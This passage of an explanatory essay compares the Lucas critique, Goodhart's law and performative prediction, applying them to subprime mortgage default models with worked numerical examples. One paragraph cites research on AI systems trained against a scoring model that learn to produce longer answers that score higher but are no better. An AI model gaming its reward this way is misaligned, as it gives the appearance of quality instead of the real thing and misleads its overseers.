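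The new element is θ(λ), meaning that the parameters θ depend on the policy rule λ. The analyst's simulation includes a new rule's effect on the economy through x but leaves out its effect through θ. Better data can't fix this, because an analyst who knew θ exactly under the old rule would still have the wrong θ for the new one.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Some economists read it as a menu, on which a government could choose more inflation and get more jobs. In Lucas's version, each supplier sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price goes up, customers may want more of the product, in which case it pays to produce more, or all prices may be rising, in which case it doesn't. The supplier can't tell which, so it assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more.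 Across the economy, this gives

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for decades (invented figures). In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend. An analyst who studies the record will correctly find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of extra output. The government now aims for 6 percent inflation every year. According to the old relationship, output should stay 2 percent above trend permanently. But once suppliers expect 6 percent, the difference in the brackets is zero, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6 percent.

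The slope k can change too. In Lucas's model, it is proportional to the share of the variance in price surprises that comes from changes in demand for particular products rather than from general inflation. If the two sources vary equally and an erratic policy then triples the variance of general inflation, that share falls from one half to one quarter. Suppliers learn to read less into a higher price, so k falls by half.

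Lucas thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, and he praised forecasters who kept refitting their equations and ignored data from before 1947. Their methods let the parameters θ drift and tracked the changes. But a model's success at predicting the next quarter under a familiar policy was no evidence that it could predict the effects of an unfamiliar one. An investor who bought subprime loans in 2005 had a harder task than a quarterly forecaster, because the record of defaults took two years to complete and the way investors bought loans changed in the meantime.

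### The argument applied to mortgages

In the mortgage version, y is whether loans default and θ is the list of weights in the default model. The people who adapt are the lenders, and λ describes how investors buy loans, meaning how many they buy and on what evidence. No government set this rule. However, Lucas let λ cover "policy and other 'shocks'", and his logic requires only that lenders face a rule and respond to it. The argument then has three premises:

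1. The weights in a default model depend on how lenders screen borrowers.
2. How lenders screen depends on how investors buy loans.
3. The way investors bought loans changed.

If all three are true, weights fitted before the change do not carry over to loans made after it.

It follows almost from arithmetic that the model's weights depend on screening. The earlier example of a thousand identical files showed how the default rate changes when a lender stops screening, and the odd weight that Rajan and colleagues found on small down payments may be a real instance. But we can't tell from this dependence how large the effect was, and Palmer's results make a large decline in unrecorded screening after 2003 unlikely.

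The claim that screening depended on how loans were bought is the least certain of the three. The history of farm mortgages and the growing uniformity of interest rates support it, but researchers still dispute the cleanest evidence, which comes from loans near the credit score cutoff of 620.

Investors took a far larger share of new subprime loans in 2006 than in 1997, and CDO managers replaced more careful buyers. Investors may have followed the same rule throughout and just had more money to spend. In that case, in Lucas's terms, x changed while λ stayed the same. The distinction makes little difference to a lender, because the chance that a given loan would sell rose either way.

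The conclusion follows, but it doesn't include the size of the error. The old weights could be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points, and the argument would be equally valid. Rajan and colleagues also write that the breakdown was "systematic, and therefore predictable", because it should occur among borrowers for whom soft information matters most. This is true of the pattern, but the timing and the amount are much harder to predict, since Lucas expected θ to move predictably only when everyone understands the new rule. If policy changes through a series of unannounced decisions, people learn about it gradually, and he thought no econometrician could predict how θ would move along the way. Securitization grew this way, over ten years and without an announcement.

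The Lucas critique also applies to a default model that nobody uses. A model fitted in 2000 and never used would have been as wrong by 2006 as an identical model that investors consulted every day, because lenders were responding to the buyers of their loans and not to the model's weights. So the critique can explain how a change in lending made the models fail, but it doesn't support the claim that the models changed lending.

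### What drifting weights can prove

The Lucas critique predicts unstable weights, but they aren't proof of it. Lucas noted that not all drift comes from people adapting to policy, and gave technological change as another source. In mortgages, the obvious other source is house prices. Kiefer and Mayock showed that these can change a model's weights without any change in lending.

The drift in the weights is only weak evidence that lending changed. Suppose you think it equally likely that lending did or did not change. Suppose also that the weights had a 99 percent chance of drifting if lending changed, and a 90 percent chance if it did not, because house prices would still have moved them. Learning that the weights drifted should then raise your belief that lending changed from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

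A more informative test compares relationships that faced the same shocks when only some were exposed to the policy. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports such a test by Andersen from 1985. He studied several measures of the money supply in a range of developed countries. In each country, the measure the authorities targeted related to the economy differently from the others. An oil shock would presumably have disturbed the untargeted measures too.

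The closest thing to a test of the Lucas critique in the mortgage research is the earlier comparison of full- and low-documentation loans from the same areas. The models made larger errors on low-documentation loans, which is better evidence for the critique than any amount of drift in the models' weights, provided that a downturn does not hit low-documentation borrowers harder.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

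Economists accepted Lucas's logic much faster than they agreed on its importance. Keynesian economists, whose models he had attacked, tested whether changes in policy and behaviour could account for the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and generally looked elsewhere for the explanation. The economist Stanley Fischer observed in 1996 that practising econometricians routinely acknowledged the critique, then said either that it did not apply to their work or that they had dealt with it.

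Lucas's evidence on the size of the error consisted mainly of calculations. He considered a tax credit for firms that invest. Firms invest somewhat more if they believe the credit is permanent, but they hurry to use it if they think it will vanish next year. With plausible values for depreciation and the cost of capital, the temporary credit had up to about seven times the effect of the permanent one. For a credit that was absent for five years on average and then lasted for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures show that the error can be very large when a policy works by changing what people expect, but not how often policies work that way. Lucas also assumed that firms knew how the credit worked and adjusted within a year.

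Real tests are difficult because major policy changes are rare and tend to come during crises, when much else is changing too. A study that finds no effect may have had too few cases to detect one.

Lucas's remedy, which was to estimate how θ depends on λ and then compare one rule with another, also has a problem. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* recounts that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed this strategy "is itself vulnerable to the logic of the Lucas critique". People who can learn a policy rule can also learn that governments change their rules. They will then act partly on the rule they expect next, so the analyst can't assume that a new rule comes as a complete surprise and that everyone then expects it to last forever. Grossman's answer was to model the choice of policy too.

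Economists also disagree about how well people foresee the effects of a rule. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, accepted that people won't keep making the same systematic mistake forever, but thought it ridiculous to assume that everyone knows the true model of the economy. He preferred theories in which people learn, often by watching one another. These theories seem to describe investors in subprime securities better than that assumption does, since the cushions against losses on top-rated securities hardly allowed for the coming errors. The Lucas critique still applies if investors didn't foresee those errors, because it only requires that lenders noticed what they could sell.

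### Goodhart's remark about money

Goodhart's law comes from a more specific failure. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were estimating how the amount of money people held depended on factors such as income and interest rates. Hacche reports in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* that one of them concluded such equations explained past movements well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed money and credit. In a paper from the following years, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

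Other countries had similar trouble. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. Of the several measures of money, each bank tended to choose the one with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law (2018)* that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

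Goodhart meant his law as "a humorous, throwaway line". It rested on limited observation and, unlike the Lucas critique, had no theory behind it. Chance could also explain part of what he saw. If you pick the measure with the best record out of several, some of that record was probably luck, so the measure will tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to your choice.

Most people know Goodhart's law from a shorter version that Strathern wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is narrower than the original, because a bank can use a statistical regularity to control something without asking anyone to reach a particular number.

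The amount of pressure on a measure also matters. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) named sterling M3, the British government's preferred measure of money, as the prime example of Goodhart's law. It joked that sterling M3 would doubtless become "as good as gold" now that the Chancellor had set a target so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention to it. Likewise, default models that lenders and investors ignored would have given nobody a reason to change anything.

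Goodhart thinks his law includes the main point of the Lucas critique but is somewhat more general, because it also covers the people who set the target. Authorities want to show they have met their targets, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the results.

### A risk model that everyone uses

Before the subprime boom, *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) extended Goodhart's law to banking with this corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published the working paper the next year. Daníelsson was writing mainly about value-at-risk, which regulators use to measure the risk in a bank's trading. At the level they require, value-at-risk is the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred.

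Daníelsson argues that when many banks use similar risk models, the models change the market they are meant to forecast. Most risk models assume that markets are like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. In the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40, which put many institutions over their risk limits at once. They all sold risky assets and bought safe ones. The selling made prices swing further, so the models helped create a market unlike the calm one their data came from.

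His other example is the stock market crash of 1987, when many institutions followed the same automatic trading strategy to limit their losses. He says regulation played no direct role in that crash. The corollary is therefore narrower than his evidence, which suggests the trouble starts when many people act on similar models, whether or not a regulator requires it. He also accepts that the comparison with the weather does little harm if few people use risk models.

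Risk models can fail without any such feedback. Daníelsson tested standard models on daily prices from the 1990s, making about 2,500 forecasts per dataset, and divided the number of losses that exceeded the forecast by the number expected. A perfect model scores 1, and he considered 0.8 to 1.2 acceptable. One common type of model scored between 0.37 and 2.18. Every method overestimated the risk of bonds, and panic selling by the models' users is unlikely to explain that.

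After the crisis he put the point more strongly, writing that the financial system changes "immediately" when people put models to use (reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *The myth of the riskometer*, 2009). The mortgage data do not support this. Rating agencies began to adopt models of individual loans in the mid-1990s, yet in the placebo test Rajan and colleagues' default model still worked fairly well on loans made in 1999 and 2000. Traders can react to a breached limit within hours, but if lenders responded to default models or to the investors who used them, they did so over years.

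Rajan and colleagues warn regulators, much as Daníelsson does, that market participants could undermine rules that rely on default models, such as the Basel II standards for bank capital. Their evidence concerns investors' use of hard information, so it doesn't show that such a rule has failed.

### Which mortgage facts does Goodhart's law cover?

The one-sentence version of Goodhart's law doesn't specify how a measure goes wrong when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The table pairs each with the closest case from mortgage lending.

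| Variant | How the measure fails | Closest case in mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers do less well than their scores imply | An investor picks the securities whose risk the model most underestimates |
| Extremal | Strong selection leads to cases where the old relationship does not hold | CDOs combine BBB securities from many mortgage pools |
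| Causal | It was correlated with the goal but did not produce it, so raising it achieves nothing | A default model treats a smaller down payment as slightly safer |
| Adversarial | Somebody games it | Appraisers inflate house values, and borrowers hide second mortgages |

*Embedded Agency (2019)* illustrates the regressional variant of Goodhart's law with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. A well-fitted default model already allows for this because it gives a probability of default for each kind of loan file, so some borrowers with high scores are expected to default. But if a model overrates some securities and underrates others, an investor who picks those with the highest interest rate for a given rating will tend to end up with the overrated ones. This probably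 happened, but none of the mortgage studies measured it.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure works in ordinary cases, but strong selection on it leads to unusual cases where it may not. CDOs are a fairly good example, because the search for AAA debt led banks to combine thin layers of mortgage securities that were safe in ordinary years but likely to fail together in a bad one. But it took a fall in house prices to expose the mistake, so selection was only part of the cause.

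*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies AI systems trained to earn high scores from another model, illustrates the causal variant with long answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the scoring model may learn to reward length, and the AI system will then produce longer answers that are no better. The odd weight on down payments has the same structure if Rajan and colleagues are right that it reflected lenders' extra caution. An investor who trusted the weight and bought more loans with small down payments would have got them without the extra caution. Nobody has shown that an investor did this.

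People usually have the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law in mind, and it certainly occurred. But it does not seem to have been the main cause of the harm, since Palmer found that false records explain little of the increase in defaults. Issuers also built pools to suit the rating agencies' tests, but the agencies probably wanted some of this, such as spreading loans across the country.

Several important facts fit none of the four. One is the fall in house prices, except to the extent that the models' optimistic predictions had caused the earlier rise. Another is that the lender stopped telephoning employers, a check that its files did not record. The credit scores in those files were genuine, and nobody had tried to raise them. This change fits the Lucas critique much better, because if it counted as gaming the measure, every neglected duty would too.

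The rating agencies' apparent loosening of standards to keep customers also falls outside the four variants. It is closer to Goodhart's own point about authorities who look away, though the agencies were protecting their fees and had no target of their own to meet.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Their result is useful when someone pushes a measure towards its limit. Subprime lenders did not do that with credit scores, since the average score hardly changed from 2003 on. The harm came from what lenders stopped checking about borrowers with ordinary scores.

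### Three cases that separate the two ideas

Suppose investors start to buy 80 percent of a lender's loans instead of 20 percent, at prices that depend on the recorded facts. The lender stops interviewing applicants. Its minimum score stays the same, and no borrower tries to raise her own score. This is a plain case of the Lucas critique, because a new buying rule changed behaviour and the behaviour changed the weights. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law doesn't apply, because nobody had a target. Goodhart's original wording is vaguer. One could say that investors put pressure on a regularity "for control purposes" when they relied on it to set prices, but they weren't trying to control anything.

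The buying rule could also stay fixed for ten years while, in the sixth, a website explains how to raise a credit score by 30 points for one month and thousands of applicants follow the advice. Goodhart's law covers this case exactly. The Lucas critique covers it only if borrowers were still gradually learning how to respond to the existing rule, which Lucas allowed for. If the trick was new, it is closer to the technological change in his note, which shifts θ while λ stays fixed, so an analyst who watched only for policy changes would miss it.

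The last case is a model that a bank keeps secret. Secrecy gives some protection against adversarial behaviour, because borrowers can't easily aim at a score whose formula they don't know. But people can still learn from the model's decisions, as issuers could from the cushions that rating agencies required. Secrecy doesn't protect against regressional or extremal failures, which can happen even when no one is reacting to the model. It also doesn't prevent the kind of response Lucas described, because a lender can notice which loans sell without knowing the investor's formula, just as a household can respond to a tax cut without reading the Treasury's model.

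Lucas advised against secrecy. He wrote that if policymakers want to forecast how citizens will respond, they "must take the latter into their confidence", because people respond predictably only to rules they understand. A bank that worries about manipulation has a good reason to hide its model, but hiding it makes it harder to predict how people will respond to the decisions they can see. Whether manipulation or unpredictability matters more depends on how easily people can fake the recorded facts.

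Both apply to mortgages, but to different events. The Lucas critique fits the decline in screening, so far as it happened, while Goodhart's law fits the inflated appraisals and some of the pool-building. The present choice between two credit scores could turn out to fit either. Lenders may pick whichever score is higher, which is gaming, and they can do so only because the rule for buying loans changed.

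### What each idea would have you do

The Lucas critique implies that modellers should model the behaviour that produces the data. Besides facts about the borrower, a default model for 2006 would have included how each lender sold its loans, what share it kept, and how long it waited for a buyer. It could then have weighted loans from a lender that kept most of its loans differently from loans from one that sold nearly all of them.

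Rajan and colleagues, for example, did not have the data this requires. Even with the data, the prediction can depend on numbers that nobody measures. In the earlier example, the share of loans a lender could sell before it stopped screening depended heavily on the cost of an interview. An investor who had the right theory but misjudged that cost slightly would have been wrong about the year the lender stopped screening.

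Goodhart's law suggests relying less on any one measure. An investor could have added several measures, or called the employers for a random sample of loans each month. The random sample is more useful because it checks something the files don't contain, whereas a lender can satisfy five recorded measures as easily as one and still skip the interview. Daníelsson goes further and recommends against basing financial regulation on risk models at all. If regulation is necessary, he prefers capital requirements that vary with conditions, or schemes in which institutions insure one another. But whoever prices that insurance would probably want a risk model.

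The two remedies can be combined. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a prediction model fitted on honest data and then used on people who can alter their recorded facts at a known cost. They find that common fitting methods, which deliberately shrink the weights, produce biased predictions in this setting. For some kinds of cost, they propose judging each possible set of weights by the manipulation it would provoke.

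Suppose a bank's current weight on credit scores makes it worthwhile for every borrower to inflate her score by 20 points. The bank should then treat a 640 as a 620. If it doubled the weight, borrowers would gain more from a high score and would inflate theirs by 40 points, so the bank should treat a 640 as a 600. To choose between the two weights, the bank should compare how well each would work on the inflated scores it would produce, not on the honest scores in the bank's old data.

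This applies Lucas's approach to Goodhart's problem, and it requires the same kind of knowledge, in this case the cost of manipulation. A bank could perhaps estimate what it costs a borrower to raise her score by 20 points. The approach would help less with the lender that stopped telephoning employers, because the facts in that lender's files were true.

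## What does performative prediction add, and would retraining have fixed the models?

Hennessy and Goodhart's bank chooses its weights by working out what data each set of weights would produce. Performative prediction applies this idea to every way using a model can change its data, so it also covers a lender that stops interviewing applicants. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues started the field with *Performative Prediction* (2020), setting out the mathematics and examining when retraining solves the problem. Retraining means refitting a model on data gathered while an earlier version was in use, and it is the standard response to changing data, whatever the cause. In the mortgage market, it would probably have improved the predictions, but slowly, and there is little reason to think it would have made lenders more careful.

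### Data that depend on the model

Most machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. The analyst looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far each prediction is from the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once somebody deploys the model with parameters θ. In a mortgage default model, θ is the list of weights, and D(θ) describes the loans lenders make, and how many of them default, when investors use those weights to price loans.

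A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one loan with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because changing them changes both the predictions and the loans. As a result, "the best model" can mean two things. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, so finding it means judging each candidate on the data it would produce. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so refitting it on that data gives the same parameters. If nobody reacts to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and both are the ordinary best fit.

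An analyst can easily check whether a model is stable by refitting it on current data and seeing whether anything fits better. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because the analyst can't tell from current data how other models would perform after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A bank with a stable default model would see its predictions confirmed every year and have no sign that a different model might have led to safer loans.

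### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and

chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX. μ measures how much the feature matters by itself, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the toss. Suppose both are 0.2. If a model predicts 50 percent for every coin, coins with X = +1 land heads 70 percent of the time.

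An analyst who fits a model to those records gets θ = 0.20 and predicts 70 percent. Deploying this model raises the true rate to 74 percent. Repeated refitting gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast matches the true rate. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The table gives the results for coins with X = +1, using squared error as the loss.

| Model | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Loss from predicting the wrong rate | Loss from chance | Total loss |
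|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old records, θ = 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum, θ = 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

Even a forecaster who knows a coin's exact rate can't predict each toss with certainty, and the loss from chance is highest for a fair coin. The optimal model's prediction is off by almost seven percentage points, but by exaggerating the coin's bias it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by fitting the existing data "learning" and lowering it by changing the data "steering". Moving from the stable model to the optimum would add 0.0069 to the loss if the coins stayed as they were, but changing the coins subtracts 0.0111.

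### Low loss can come from bad outcomes

Now let heads mean default and X = +1 mean a risky borrower, who pays more interest when the bank predicts a higher risk. Under the optimum, 77 percent of risky borrowers default instead of 75 percent. The bank's loss is lower partly because it pushed some people into default, which made their outcomes easier to predict.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) studied this side effect in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. In one of their examples, a company estimates how often its drug works, and patients' belief in the drug also helps them recover. Suppose 60 percent of patients would recover without any announcement, and the actual cure rate is a weighted average that puts 80 percent of the weight on that rate and 20 percent on the announced rate. If the company announces 60 percent, it will be right. But by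 their formula, the announcement with the lowest loss is 63.3 percent, which exaggerates the cure rate but also raises it slightly, to 60.7 percent. If the rate without an announcement were 40 percent, the lowest loss would come from announcing 36.7 percent, which would reduce the cure rate to 39.3 percent.

This does not mean forecasters should always ignore the effect of their predictions. When outcomes move against the forecast, as traffic does, Tsoy and colleagues find that a forecaster who ignores the reaction shifts the outcome further than one who minimizes performative risk. Their results come from a single yes-or-no variable with a simple linear response, so they indicate the direction of these effects rather than their size.

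### Retraining a default model

In the coin example, outcomes move towards the prediction. If lenders screen less when investors think loans are safe, outcomes in the mortgage market move away from it. A simple invented formula shows what retraining does in that case:

actual default rate = 18 − k × p

Here p is the model's predicted default rate, in percent, and k is how strongly lenders react to it. A low prediction raises the price at which loans sell, so lenders screen borrowers less carefully, and more of them default. The first model predicts 6 percent because that was the default rate on older loans, which nobody had priced with the model. After each round, the analyst replaces the prediction with the default rate just observed.

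| Round | Predicted, k = 0.5 | Actual, k = 0.5 | Predicted, k = 1.2 | Actual, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.75 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 13.6 |

With k = 0.5, the predictions alternate above and below 12 percent, moving half as far from it each time, and settle there. With k = 1.2, each swing is larger than the last. A high prediction frightens investors, so lenders become strict and few borrowers default. The refitted model then predicts so little risk that lenders relax even more than before. Since a default rate can't fall below zero, the swings eventually stop growing, and the rate jumps between 0 and 18 percent. The size of the first error is a poor guide to whether the predictions will settle, as it was larger in the case where they did.

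When retraining works, it corrects the forecast without restoring the old default rate. Once the model predicts a 12 percent default rate, it is accurate and investors can pay a fair price, but twice as many borrowers default as before.

The optimum is different again. With k = 0.5 and squared error on each loan, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that 21.5 percent of loans will default, and only about 7 percent then do. This model overstates the risk threefold, so lenders would refuse or overcharge many people who would have repaid. The loss doesn't include the harm to them.

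### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

1. The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a certain amount, γ, as the parameters move away from the best fit.
2. The loss is smooth, so a small change in the data or the parameters can change its slope only slightly. The number β limits that change.
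3. The data are not too sensitive to the model. Moving the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance that the points in one must travel to turn it into the other. After n rounds of retraining, the remaining gap between the model and the stable one is at most

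(εβ/γ)ⁿ × the original gap

In the mortgage formula with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is k, so the theorem guarantees convergence if k is below 1. With k = 0.5, the gap halves each round, as in the table.

The case of k = 1.2 violates only the condition on sensitivity. It still has a stable prediction, 8.2 percent, but retraining moves away from it. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and independently Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the retraining theorem as a counterpart to this result. The theorem gives conditions under which ordinary refitting will find a self-consistent forecast, while the 1954 result shows only that one exists.

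If the response does jump, there may be no stable model for retraining to find. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. The same thing happens in the earlier example of a thousand identical loan files when the lender sells between about 37 and 44 percent of its loans. If the model predicts 7.1 percent, the default rate of screened loans, the lender stops screening and 12 percent default. Once the model is refitted and predicts 12 percent, the lender starts screening again.

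The other two conditions matter even when the model barely changes the data. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve, the best parameter is always at one end of its range, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can jump from one end to the other however weak the model's effect on the data. They also prove that retraining can fail to settle if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. These conditions are needed only for a guarantee, so a model that violates them may still settle.

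In practice, the sensitivity condition is the hardest to trust. Jessica's blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* describes people who oversee a model's decisions. If an update makes the model more accurate but contradicts what they expect, they may stop trusting it and make all the decisions themselves. A small change in the parameters would then cause a large change in behaviour. Investors who buy everything with a top rating and nothing below it could cause similar jumps.

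When retraining does converge, the stable model may also be nearly as good as the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close if the data react weakly to the model and the loss doesn't change abruptly with the data. If the data react more strongly, the two can be far apart, like the 12 and 21.5 percent above. Performative risk can have several low points even when the ordinary loss has one, so finding the optimum directly may require deploying quite different models to see what happens, and few mortgage investors would pay for that.

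### What the two-year wait does

Retraining also takes time, which the analysis so far has ignored. A 24-month default record for loans made in 2001 is complete only at the end of 2003, so a refitted model can first use those loans in 2004. With k = 0.5, a model introduced in 2001 would predict a 6 percent default rate for three years while the actual rate was 15 percent. From 2004 to 2006 it would predict 15 percent, which would be too high. From 2007 to 2009 its prediction would again be too low, by more than two points.

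Refitting every year would not speed this up, because the 2001, 2002 and 2003 vintages all reflect lenders' reaction to the same first model. The delay turns three rounds of retraining into nine years, but it doesn't affect whether retraining settles in this example. Investors could have tracked early missed payments instead of waiting. But for a typical subprime loan, those came before the interest rate reset, so tracking them would have missed some of the defaults.

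*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a February 2026 survey of the field, describes a further delay. People may need years to learn how to react to a new model, and data collected before then do not show the model's full effect. The survey identifies no way to avoid this delay if deploying real models is the only way to learn how people react.

Rajan and colleagues refitted their model every year, but its average error for 2006 loans was still 15.1 percentage points, so refitting could not keep up with the changing loans in their exercise. No investor priced loans with the refitted weights, so the exercise doesn't test how lenders would have responded to the higher predictions.

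Their own theory suggests that some lenders would not have responded to the model's predictions. For a lender that sells every loan and never screens, D(θ) is the same whatever the model predicts. Refitting the model once on complete records would then correct its predictions, but lending would stay as careless as before. In that case, the sale of the loans caused the shift in the data, not the model's predictions.

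### Real borrowers with an invented reaction

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on credit data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression on ten facts about each person. They assumed that borrowers could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. Each borrower changed these facts to look safer, but larger changes cost her disproportionately more. This led to a simple rule:

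new value = old value − ε × the model's weight on that fact

A larger ε means that people can change their files more easily. After each round of changes, the researchers refitted the model on the altered files. The weights settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when it was large. In a version with only two facts, the stable model was close to the optimum when the reaction was weak, and the weights swung back and forth when the reaction was strong.

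Perdomo and colleagues also tried a gentler form of retraining that moves the weights only part of the way each time. For small values of ε, the weights settled even though none of the values tested met the conditions of their theorem for that method, so those conditions were stricter than necessary.

This experiment is less relevant to the mortgage crisis than its subject suggests. It used data on real borrowers and their debts, but the researchers invented how borrowers react to the score and assumed that changing a file never changes whether the borrower defaults. It therefore tests how well retraining works when borrowers game a score. A lender that stops phoning employers causes the opposite problem, in which the files are accurate but the outcomes change.

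Researchers call it "outcome performativity" when a prediction changes the outcome but not the recorded facts. The standard example is a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and then gives them extra help. This is closer to the mortgage case, although careless lending also changes which borrowers the files describe. Outcome performativity is hard to measure. If a model gives the same prediction to every borrower with the same file, an analyst can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the file. The credit score cutoff of 620 helps with this problem.

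According to the survey, nobody is known to have built a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data each produced. So nobody knows the value of k for mortgages, or whether a straight line is the right shape.

### Where the framework does not fit mortgages

The basic framework has one model with one owner. A subprime loan passed through a credit score, a lender's rules, a rating agency's model and often a CDO model, and the owners of these systems had different goals. By 2025, researchers had extended the framework to several decision makers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Narang and co-authors (2023) studied a population that reacts to competing models at once, and found conditions under which retraining all the models together converges.

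Those conditions matter because models that would each be stable if retrained alone can become unstable when retrained together. Suppose three rating agencies each predict a default rate, and the actual rate is 18 percent minus 0.4 times the sum of their predictions. If one agency retrains while the others keep their predictions fixed, its predictions settle. If all three start at 6 percent and retrain together, their predictions swing by growing amounts, as a single model's would with k = 1.2, and no agency could find the problem by measuring only its own influence.

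The framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. But a lender that has dismissed its loan officers can't immediately resume careful screening. Brown and co-authors (2022) dropped the assumption by replacing the distribution map with a "transition map", in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In a simple version, only some people react in each round and the rest carry on as before.

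Slow reactions can help. If only half of the lenders respond in each round, the unstable example with k = 1.2 settles, with predictions of 6, 8.4, 8.2 and 8.2 percent. But gradual change also makes a model look safer at first than it is, because the first error is 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.8. Some effects may not settle. The method for finding a long-run optimum assumes that using one model forever leads to one lasting distribution of data. That assumption is hard to believe for a housing boom, which can end while every model stays the same.

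In another extension, by Góis and co-authors (2024), people can lose trust in a model after it makes inaccurate predictions. This may fit 2007 better than the basic framework does, since many investors who had relied on ratings stopped buying rather than just adjusting the prices they offered.

Outside shocks are the most serious mismatch between performative prediction and the mortgage case, because Palmer attributes so much of the default wave to house prices. Suppose a fall in prices raises the 18 in the formula to 30. A model that had settled at 12 percent, with k = 0.5, would then face a default rate of 24 percent. The model's stability would not have prevented this, because it lasts only while the map stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues leave such shocks out because researchers who study data that change for any reason have struggled to agree on a common language and objective.

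The closest remedy in the survey comes from Xue and Sun, who choose the model with the best worst-case performance across a range of distribution maps near the estimated one. A shock within that range would then do less damage. But the user must choose how wide to make the range, and someone who in 2005 thought a national fall in house prices unlikely would probably have made it too narrow.

### Performativity and counterperformativity

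Machine-learning researchers took the word "performative" from philosophy by way of sociology. In a 1956 radio talk, the philosopher J. L. Austin used it for utterances that perform an act rather than describe one, such as "I do" at a wedding. The sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics, arguing that an economic model can also shape the market it represents.

MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* gives the example of the Black–Scholes model, which calculates a price for an option, such as the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, prices were 30 to 40 percent higher than the model implied. One of the first traders to use the model telephoned Myron Scholes in a panic to say it was a joke. Scholes persuaded him that the market was wrong, and the trader asked his firm for more money to sell the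 overpriced options. Such selling would tend to push prices towards the model's. Some traders also quoted prices straight from sheets of calculations that Fischer Black sold. MacKenzie and Bamford are cautious about how much of the later change in prices to credit to the model, because they consider the precise causes difficult or impossible to determine.

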